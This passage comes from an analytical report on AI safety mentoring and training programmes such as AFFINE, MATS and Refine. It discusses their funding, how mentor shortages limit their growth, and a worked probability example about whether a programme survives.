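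One participant called AFFINE the best AI safety event they had attended and credited the organisers' deep understanding of the problem. Halfway through, the organisers called everyone together and told them to focus less on visible output. Newcomers teaching one another might not have noticed that their focus had shifted that way. For future events, the organisers want to give participants even more unscheduled time, but also a particular mentor for each fellow to turn to.

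AFFINE's second seminar has not taken place yet. In a mid-2026 funding request, AFFINE scheduled it for January, but it doesn't seem to have announced exact dates or mentors since. The three organisers planned to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they approached mentors and looked for money for the event. AFFINE received $10,000 for these preparations. PIBBSS's organisers were interested in collaborating, which could help AFFINE find both mentors and money.

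The organisers of the first seminar had hoped to choose about ten participants for a further 11-month fellowship of supported study and research, with the whole programme costing up to $1.6 million. A private funder paid for the seminar, but the fellowship is still only a plan. It would be much closer to an incubator, and would need far more from its mentors than the seminar's month of talks and conversations.

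### Size, quality and survival

The shortage of mentors most clearly limits the size of programmes. MATS has far more applicants than places, and the organisations it interviewed couldn't take on many more juniors even when they had money. When AFFINE received more applications than expected, it opened an online wing whose members could watch the talks and meet one another. Individual criticism is harder to expand than recorded talks because it takes a mentor's time for each person.

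Programmes can grow past this limit by giving each participant less guidance or by using less experienced mentors. That may lower the quality of the research, though the evidence from AI Safety Camp is mixed. It can still be worthwhile if most participants would otherwise get no guidance.

There is little sign that the shortage directly closed any of the three documented programmes. The AI Safety Research Program brought in ten senior researchers for 20 participants. The CAIS Philosophy Fellowship had 13 guest speakers, and its fellows were already trained in judging arguments, so they depended less on mentors than Refine's participants did. Neither programme's organisers are known to have cancelled a cohort because they couldn't find enough experts.

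A shortage can still close a programme indirectly if it leaves the organiser as the only mentor. In the invented example of a programme that needs its money, organiser and host every year, the organiser stayed with probability 0.7. Suppose that there are two mentors, that either could run the programme alone, and that each independently stays with the same probability. The chance that at least one stays is

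1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91,

and the chance of another cohort rises from about 0.45 to

0.8 × 0.91 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58.

Guaranteed funding would raise it only to 0.56, so in this example a second mentor would improve the programme's chance of survival slightly more. A second mentor would help less if both mentors were likely to leave for the same reason. That could easily have happened at Refine, because the obvious candidates were Shimi's colleagues on the epistemology team, whose research drew him away.
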